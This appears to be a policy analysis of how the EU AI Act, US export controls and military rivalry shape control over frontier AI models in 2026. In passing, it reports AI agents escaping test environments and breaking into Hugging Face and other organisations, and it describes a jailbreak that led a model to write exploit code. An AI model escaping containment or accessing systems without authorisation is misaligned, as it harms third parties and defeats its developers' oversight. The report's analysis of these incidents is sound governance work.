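The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* exempts a developer from its duties for a model it uses purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) concludes that the exemption for internal use does not cover these models. Frontier models almost certainly belong to this class, so their developers cannot rely on the exemption.

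But a model without an exemption can still fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is using for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

Pistillo argues that most internal use counts as placing a model on the market anyway. Companies usually build a model into a system, such as a coding agent, and give that system to their staff. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union", and Recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as being on the market.

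This argument is strongest if the company's staff in Paris or Dublin use the agent. If only staff in San Francisco use it, the company has put nothing into service in the Union. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if European staff receive the agent's research results, because it covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. That would probably achieve little, because this rule covers systems rather than models, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones. An agent that writes code for AI researchers is unlikely to be high-risk.

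A developer could therefore avoid the question by keeping its strongest internal model away from its EU offices. Staff in London, where Google DeepMind is based, could still use it because Britain is no longer in the EU.

Pistillo considers EU law on developers' internal use of their models unsettled. California, the developers' home state, passed a law on frontier AI in 2025 that expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from such use.

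### One model from training to release

Suppose that a Californian company trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and intends to sell it worldwide.

| Month | What the company does | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| January | Trains and tests the model in the United States | Mostly not yet. The company has to notify the Commission about the computing threshold, and must be able to show later how it managed risks at this stage |
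| June | Lets American staff use the model to write code and design its successor | Probably not |
| August | Gives staff in Paris the same access | Arguably yes, on Pistillo's reading |
| October | Supplies the model to the Pentagon for a classified planning system | Not to the Pentagon's system |
| December | Releases the model in Europe | Yes, with all the duties for systemic-risk models. The Pentagon's system stays outside |

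The six-month gap between internal use and release is realistic. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release.

If the company cancels the December release, the Commission may never receive a report on the model. It could still learn something when the successor goes on sale, but by then the company will already have used the older model to build it. Developers that sign the Code of Practice must assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. An assessment of the successor should therefore consider whether the older model introduced faults while helping to build it.

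### The first test of the law

In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems. All three developers sell models in Europe, but the incidents happened during testing, which the Act mostly excludes.

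Soares reported that the Commission had sent developers its first formal requests for information by 21 September. According to Constantin, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the AI Office's scientific advisers on 9 October that the questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

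Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service.

A Commission official expressed the opposing view to Euronews, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

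The wording of the Act favours Scannell on this point. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its intended purpose, either to a user or for the company's own use in the Union. OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face, and breaking into the company was not the agent's intended purpose. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions effects on the EU market, but it describes the risks a provider must manage, not which models the Act covers. The exception for testing in real-world conditions might help the Commission, though it seems meant for trials that a developer plans.

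Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori compared the problem with EU product-liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asked whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

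The Commission may be moving towards Gori's second option. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. This is a better legal theory because the Commission would only have to show that the developer had duties for the model and managed the risks badly, not that an escape amounts to a release.

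The developer has those duties if it sells the model in Europe, even if the version that escaped is not the one on sale. The Commission considers a model's life to begin when its pre-training run starts, so a test version and a public version from the same run would probably count as one model.

| Which model escaped, and whom it harmed | Covered if harm in the EU is enough | Covered as a failure of risk assessment |
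|---|---|---|
| A version of a model on sale in the EU; a European company | Yes | Yes |
| A version of a model on sale in the EU; only people elsewhere | No | Yes |
| A model the developer never releases; a European company | Yes | Probably not |
| A model the developer never releases; only people elsewhere | No | No |

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal belongs in the last row, unless OpenAI put some version of that model on sale in Europe.

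OpenAI breached Hugging Face in July, and it could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what it did before 2 August, when the Commission could first enforce the duties. A failure that continued into August would be easier to punish. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The answers about later changes could show whether the companies were still breaking the rules after 2 August.

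Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required under the Act on a test incident in May involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

Even if the Commission wins, some of its remedies suit products better than experiments. For example, withdrawing a model from sale has no effect if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. Pandit thinks regulators should instead specify what they can demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

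### Is the gap growing?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their computing power goes to unreleased models. Pistillo notes that researchers commonly assume a developer's best model at any time is an internal one. If so, the AI Office usually cannot yet do much about the most capable model in the world. The Act does cover the frontier models that the European public can use, and the Commission can examine their history after release.

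One way to measure the gap is to compare the best internal model with the best public one. If a developer uses a model internally for L months before release, and the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every d months, then the internal model can complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Pistillo cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, if a company held a model back for six months before release, as with GPT-4, its internal model could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its public model could. If task length doubled every three and a half months, the same delay would give a factor of 3.3. If competition cut the delay to two months at that faster rate, the factor would fall to 1.5.

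Faster progress therefore widens the gap and faster release narrows it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 only ten weeks apart, which suggests that competition is keeping some delays short. But a developer that uses AI to improve AI has a reason to keep its best research model to itself. OpenAI said in 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. If such systems do most of a company's research, systems that the company may never sell will make a growing share of the decisions that shape new models.

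This supports the premise about uses outside civil law, but it does not show that the decline is inevitable. Uuk reports that campaigners and members of the European Parliament recently asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their computing use, which could help officials notice large unreleased models. The EU could also amend the Act to cover internal use expressly, as California has done. That would not require a treaty change, whereas taking over national security from the member states would. The EU could require any company that sells a model in Europe to manage the risks of all its models, including unreleased ones, and a developer could escape that rule only by giving up its European customers.

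## How far does the US government decide who may use frontier models?

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government used export controls to require a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models. Export controls let a state require a licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. The government had never before used them to control access to an AI model. The episode is the strongest evidence so far for the premise that the home government makes more of the decisions about frontier AI as models become more capable.

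### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. As with the later 5.1 versions, Fable was for the public, and Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, was only for selected partners. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

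Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person". The term covers anyone, anywhere, who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and companies incorporated outside the US, so it included some of Anthropic's staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

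Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) also reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, but its evidence comes from anonymous sources.

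In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had described it only verbally. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all could write the same exploit. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official gave Politico a different account, saying officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate and had turned to export controls as a last resort.

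Reports disagree about when the controls ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) settles most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to selected partners |
| 12 June | Washington requires a licence for foreigners, and Anthropic switches it off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Still off | Washington lets approved organisations use it, including their foreign employees |
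| 30 June | Washington lifts the controls | Washington lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to a set of US organisations |

Reports that give July as the end date refer to Fable 5's return to service. The end of the licence requirement changed little for Mythos 5 abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply foreign partners, but it was still coordinating with the government over which of them could have the model. ENISA did not start testing it until September, about ten weeks later.

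To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, a share of its computing power, and its reports on misuse before publication. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. European customers got back a model whose safeguards Anthropic had changed to satisfy the US government.

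### Was it legal?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It was new for such a letter to cover every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has regularly sent these letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to particular buyers in China.

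He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on the department's regulations, which let it require a licence where a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Madrid sends a prompt to Fable, the model stays on the provider's servers. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

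The department could answer that foreigners can copy a model by using it. In distillation, a rival laboratory asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that distillation should not count as an export, because a similar kind of copying does not count for ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An engineer can slowly work back from the object code to something like the source, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

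The order's scope was also hard to justify. The rule on military intelligence applies to listed countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's order applied to Canadians too. An American legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 law requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

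Legal limits on the government's power to restrict access did not help foreign users in June. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic obeyed within hours although it disagreed. The controls ended a week after the customer sued, which is too soon for most lawsuits to have any effect. The limits would matter more if the government tried to block foreign users for a year.

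### What European leaders said and did

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission could do little more than object, because the AI Act does not require anyone to sell a model in Europe.

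The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI companies (Newsday, 2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models.

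Britain seems to have done no better than the EU, despite its close alliance with Washington. The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The report of a refusal rests on that one unnamed source, but Britain did not get an exemption.

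PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reports that Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission raised the ban with both the Trump administration and Anthropic. Shortly before the ban, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. Some reports say ENISA was already using the model when the ban was issued, but Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides were still negotiating terms for secure access.

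No public evidence shows that European pressure ended the controls. Anthropic had met American officials almost every day, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had written to Washington saying the ban took good tools away from people defending computer networks. Trump had also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the summit, and said afterwards that he no longer considered the company a threat.

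In late June, with the ban still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI hardware. Two months earlier, *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) had described the EU as outside the initiative. The ban did not stop Europe from moving closer to the United States on supply chains, and may have encouraged it. But Regnier said on 1 July that the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

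### Reviews, requests and defence contracts

An export order is the US government's bluntest way to control a model. The government has used this method only once and more often makes requests instead.

CAISI's tests depend on voluntary agreements. Olson (2026) reports in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Microsoft, Alphabet and Elon Musk's xAI agreed in May 2026 to give US officials early access to new models for national-security tests. Anthropic had worked with the government on such tests for nearly two years. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews and ruled out compulsory licences. Ten days later, his commerce secretary required Anthropic to obtain a licence.

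On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards wider release within weeks. By September the administration had a framework that let officials examine some models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the review of GPT-6 Astra was voluntary, but added, "we of course did it", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to such requests, because it had just seen the government shut down a rival's best product.

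The armed forces influence developers in a different way, as large customers. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the government signed deals with other frontier developers, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Two American law professors quoted in the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* said the Pentagon's approach was close to "a partial nationalisation of the AI industry".

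Anthropic sued in March, and in August a federal judge struck down the designation. In September the company was still fighting a second designation, made under another law. It remained in private hands and sold shares to the public in the autumn, so "nationalisation" is too strong a word for what happened. But the dispute was about what a frontier model may do in war and surveillance, and European regulators had no part in it.

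Developers have asked for more government control, if it follows clear rules. Anthropic wrote on the day of the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Amodei went further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

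Amodei's law would put Europe at a disadvantage because Washington would decide about models at the training stage, before the AI Act has much force. But European officials could at least learn from a published law which models Washington might block and why, which they could not learn from the June order.

### Is capability the cause?

According to the argument, governments will step in because models become more capable. The June order partly fits this prediction, since officials worried about a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. But capability cannot be the whole explanation. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable, yet GPT-5.5 faced no controls. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect the administration of singling out Anthropic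 after its quarrel with the Pentagon.

The quarrel cannot explain everything either. Within two weeks the government asked OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, to limit GPT-5.6, and in September it asked both companies to delay AISI's tests. According to Quartz (2026), the government had also intervened before the jailbreak, blocking some of Anthropic's attempts in the spring to give more organisations access to Mythos. The quarrel may explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, but the models' hacking abilities better explain the growing number of interventions since April.

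### How state control weakens an outside regulator

When the US government decides who may use a model, the EU has to negotiate with that government instead of the developer. The EU has leverage over a company that wants European customers and fears European fines, but it can't fine the US Commerce Department or shut it out of a market. If US and EU orders conflict, a developer will probably obey the US government, which can prosecute its executives and stop all of its foreign sales, even if the EU then fines it.

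A government can also bring other subjects into the negotiation. Europe needs American chips and military protection, and Calcara and Meyers argue that promises made to avoid US tariffs and export controls, including promises to buy large volumes of American AI chips, already shape European AI policy. A company cannot threaten tariffs or offer to lift them, so a dispute with a company alone is easier to keep to the merits of a rule.

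The home state can also shield its developers from foreign rules with trade threats or, more directly, export controls. The AI Office may demand a model's weights, but under an order like the one in June, a developer would need an American licence to hand them over, because the Office is a foreign body. The legal doubts about remote access would not apply here. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone a model's weights probably does release technology. Washington could therefore block the Commission's most powerful kind of inspection on firmer legal ground than it had for cutting off ordinary users.

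The US government has not ordered developers to refuse requests from the EU's AI Office. The June controls ended a month before the AI Office gained its powers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the Commission's questions in the autumn. Such an order might also be unnecessary, because a developer that did not want to hand over its weights could ask the US government to object and then tell the Commission that it could not comply.

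State control also keeps information secret. Lutnick sent his letter privately, and it became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later. The White House does not plan to publish its framework for reviewing models. Anthropic has promised to tell American officials about serious jailbreaks and the new safeguards it builds in response. It has made no such promise to any other government. The AI Act entitles European regulators to some of this information, but not to anything that Washington classifies.

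Secrecy was already causing practical problems in the spring. Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings (The Next Web, 2026). Selected American organisations had the model, so the knowledge gap was between countries as well as between a company and its regulators.

### Why Washington's control may stay limited

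The order lasted 18 days, and Europe lost little in that time. Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, wrote during the ban that other models could do most of the same work about as well, and that European public services did not yet depend heavily on American AI. The Commission still had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. But a ban on every developer's models would do more harm than a ban on one developer's, and the September requests covered two developers at once.

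American laboratories also depend on foreign staff. Shamir compared keeping the order in force to telling Anthropic to stop developing models, because foreign employees are crucial to that work. But Washington can easily solve this problem, as Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, shows. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 controls while leaving them in place for every organisation not on an approved list. The laboratories' dependence on foreign researchers therefore protects those researchers' access but does not help foreign users such as a hospital in Lyon.

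Foreign customers, who provided about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, are a better restraint on Washington. A long ban would have sent much of their business to competitors, some of them Chinese. But the June ban also hurt Americans, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners and cut off both. If developers learn to verify nationality, Washington will be able to exclude foreigners with less harm to American users, and fewer Americans will complain.

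Shamir, like *Europe 2031*, suggests that Europe could make a ban more damaging to the US by hosting data centres that American developers need. A reader replied under his essay that the June order relied on Anthropic's duty to obey American law, which applies wherever its servers are. That is true, and Washington could still order an American company to switch off a model running in Finland, but the proposal is meant only to deter such an order.

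Authority within the US government is also divided. On 2 September Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side", but the next day a Pentagon official said the company was still a supply-chain risk. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers, who work in Lutnick's department, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Members of both parties in Congress questioned the export order, and a court overturned one of the Pentagon's designations.

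The states also regulate AI developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The federal government therefore does not have sole control over the companies and cannot promise them that nobody else will interfere. Virkkunen told Axios in September that American safeguards often come through court cases and address much the same concerns as European law. If California wins, OpenAI may have to make its agents safer for Europeans too, in ways that a Californian court decides.

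## If AI decides military power, does access to a market still count?

In its most extreme form, the argument about the home government leaves Europe with almost nothing to bargain with. Suppose the US government expects that whichever country leads in AI will be able to defeat the others. It would see a European rule that delays American developers by a few months as a threat to the country's survival, which no amount of European revenue could offset. It would tell its developers to ignore the rule, or threaten Europe until the rule was dropped. Unlike the fast take-off scenario from the Effective Altruism Forum, this version does not need a single company to win the whole market, because the US government could protect several rival developers at once.

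A government that weighed the two sides would accept a foreign rule only if

G > rL

Suppose keeping access to the European market is worth $50 billion to a country, and it would lose $20 trillion if its rival won. Its government should then accept any European rule that raises the chance of defeat by less than a quarter of a percentage point. If the government puts no limit on what it would lose in defeat, it should reject any rule that raises the chance at all.

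But many rules hardly affect r. Reporting an incident takes little of a laboratory's time, and the AI Act's security duties could even lower r, because a stolen model would help the rival. So even with unlimited stakes, the argument works only against rules that slow development or expose secrets. Inspecting a model's weights could do both.

### A claim about war, a claim about belief and a prediction

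People who make this argument often treat three claims as one: that AI gives a decisive military advantage, that governments believe it does, and that governments will therefore shield their developers from foreign rules.

Europe could lose influence even if the military claim is false, since governments act on what they believe. In 1960 many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. It was far behind, but the belief helped justify a large American build-up.

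The prediction could also fail even if governments hold the belief. A government that thinks a model is as dangerous as a weapon may restrict the developer, as Washington did with its June 2026 export order, instead of shielding it.

### Would AI give a decisive advantage?

In 2025, Negele and colleagues reviewed the research for and against the idea that AI will decide military power. The main argument for it is that if AI automates research, the leading country could invent new weapons faster than its rivals could adapt to them. AI might also let an army run huge numbers of cheap autonomous weapons and decoys, and get more equipment out of the same factories and budget. Some writers compare the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with better technology quickly crushed the world's fourth-largest army with few losses of its own.

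Critics of the comparison reply that Iraq's army was also badly trained and badly led, had low morale and had no allies. Negele and colleagues add that most inventions do not shift military power suddenly. They list some possible exceptions, including the tank, stealth technology and the machine that helped Britain read German codes, but say such cases have been rare. The tank is a doubtful exception, because the First World War went on for two years after Britain first used it in 1916, and in 1940 Germany defeated France and its allies although they had at least as many tanks.

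A lead in AI would also have to last long enough to matter. Chinese developers are only months behind the Americans, and an army needs longer than that to build a new weapon in quantity and train people to use it. A short lead could do the most damage in cyberattacks, because they need no factories.

Nuclear weapons also limit how much military power a lead in AI could give a country. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948 anyway. Today, to prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's missiles and submarines at once. AI might help with the search, but it might also help the defender hide and protect its forces, and the studies that Negele and colleagues reviewed differ on which effect would be larger.

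A rival that expected defeat might also act to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed likely to produce a decisive lead, for example by disabling its data centres. Critics cited by Negele and colleagues think that such sabotage would be extremely difficult and that the threats could cause the war they are meant to prevent.

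On this evidence, AI will probably matter a great deal to armies, but no one has shown that it would give one nuclear power a sudden and lasting advantage over another. The best reason to think history could be a poor guide is that AI could automate research, and no earlier invention sped up the invention of the next one as directly as that would.

### What governments say and what they sell

American leaders talk as if they believed the military claim. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes the president as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Biden administration had also called American leadership in AI vital to national security. China's top leaders have also discussed AGI, but according to Negele and colleagues they talk less about winning a race and more about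 economic benefits.

American trade policy doesn't fit well with talk of AI deciding military power. In 2025 the Trump administration let the chip company Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, reportedly in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December of that year Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing performance, for a 25 per cent fee. Calcara and Meyers conclude that security, industrial policy and deal-making pull American export controls in different directions. There is a security case for the sales, since a rival that relies on American chips has less reason to develop its own. But a government that refused to accept any military risk in exchange for money would not have charged a fee.

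China had also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the H20 decision was apparently part of a deal to resume those exports. China therefore influenced US policy on a security technology by withholding something the United States needed.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The H200 was still available under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

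### Four earlier security technologies

States without a leading technology have often tried to influence the states that had it. If military stakes made bargaining useless, the states without the technology should have gained the least where those stakes were highest.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states could keep their nuclear weapons and all other members promised never to acquire any. The weaker states offered their own restraint, which was valuable because countries such as West Germany, Sweden and Japan had the industry to build a bomb. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975.

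In return, the states without nuclear weapons got a right to civilian nuclear technology, which was useful straight away, and a promise with no deadline that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. The states without nuclear weapons agreed to make it permanent, partly in exchange for a promise of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. The states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the older treaty lapse, because they had already agreed to make it permanent.

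With landmines, the weaker side went ahead without the major powers. Canada and like-minded governments and campaigners negotiated a ban outside the usual UN forum, where any one state could have blocked it. In 1997 the United States asked for an exception for Korea, the others refused, and 122 states signed without the United States, Russia or China. The signatories could offer the major powers only a better reputation. They got a ban among themselves and some restraint from the United States, even though it had not signed. In 2014 President Barack Obama said the country would follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea.

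That restraint depended on who was president and how dangerous the world looked. Trump reversed Obama's policy in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed in 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty, because they feared a Russian attack and had come to see the mines as important to their survival.

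The dispute over encryption is the closest of the four to the one over AI, because private companies made the technology and sold it around the world. For much of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally limited exported software to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everybody else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke the foreign version's encryption in eight days.

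Washington also wanted other countries to adopt "key escrow", in which a third party keeps a copy of each key for the police and intelligence agencies. European governments could offer access to a market, and their companies could supply it with alternatives to American products. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies told Congress that the controls were reducing their sales and achieving nothing, and a federal appeals court ruled against part of the controls.

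In January 2000 the US government let companies export ordinary commercial encryption products with keys of any length after a single review. That July, when the EU was about to free its own encryption exports to close partners, it removed most of the remaining limits on sales to EU countries so that American companies could compete. Foreign customers got the full-strength product, although American intelligence agencies had argued for years that this would harm national security. Market access influenced US policy through American companies, which lobbied their own government.

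Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, caused a dispute with the United States before it was built. The American system, GPS, guides missiles as well as cars. In 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object that Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a new military GPS signal. American forces would then be unable to jam Galileo on a battlefield without also jamming their own signal.

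Under a June 2004 agreement, Europe changed its signals to remove the overlap. In return, the United States accepted Galileo, and the two sides agreed on a common civilian signal so that one receiver could use both systems. Europe could make this concession only because the United States believed Europe would build the satellites. Galileo cost more than €10 billion and did not begin service until 2016.

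The weaker side still won concessions when the stakes were higher. The nuclear powers accepted a treaty on the most powerful weapons, though they gave only a vague promise about their own. Customers were enough to help lift restrictions on encryption, which few people expected to decide a war, but the nuclear and satellite bargains depended on the weaker side's ability to build the technology itself.

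Europe's position on AI is weaker than it was on Galileo, because a European promise not to build frontier models would matter little to Washington while European developers are well behind. The encryption case is more encouraging, because foreign customers again have an alternative. Chinese models, many of them free to download, could replace American ones for many uses, and American developers can point this out to their own government. But Brussels gains no influence over American models when customers switch to Chinese ones.

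### What the leading state still needs from others

Armies get much of their AI from companies that depend on commercial sales. Governments developed hydrogen bombs without such income, but frontier developers use it to pay for training. Calcara and Meyers note that export controls can deprive companies of the scale and revenue they need to keep their technical lead. If so, European sales help pay for American military power, and a US government that cares about military rivalry has a reason to protect those sales.

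This reply is limited because those sales are small compared with US defence spending. At October's pace, Anthropic earned less than about $27 billion a year in Europe, while the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. If Congress thought the country's survival depended on it, it could replace the lost revenue of one developer, and perhaps of all three. It would find it much harder to replace the investors and skilled staff whom a large world market attracts.

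Allies also supply things that money cannot quickly buy. Radar stations in England and Greenland can detect missiles heading for the United States, and American forces use bases across Europe. Rivalry with China makes some European help more valuable. To keep the best chip-making machines out of China, Washington had to press the Dutch government to stop their maker, ASML, from exporting them there. It later pressed for controls on parts from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf.

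The bases and intelligence that European countries provide to the United States are hard to turn into influence over AI rules, because national governments control them and the Commission cannot offer them in exchange for access to a model. Loyalty has not guaranteed good treatment either. Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states strongly supported American security policy, yet the Biden administration set stricter limits on their purchases of American AI chips than on those of some other EU members. The Trump administration cancelled the limits in 2025, but its stated reason was the harm to American companies.

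### Limits that the leading states want for themselves

A leading state may accept limits on AI because it fears a rival's mistakes or losing control of its own weapons. These fears could grow as the technology becomes more powerful, so the belief that AI will decide wars can lead states to accept limits as well as to race.

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits between May and November 2026. In May their leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed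 that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

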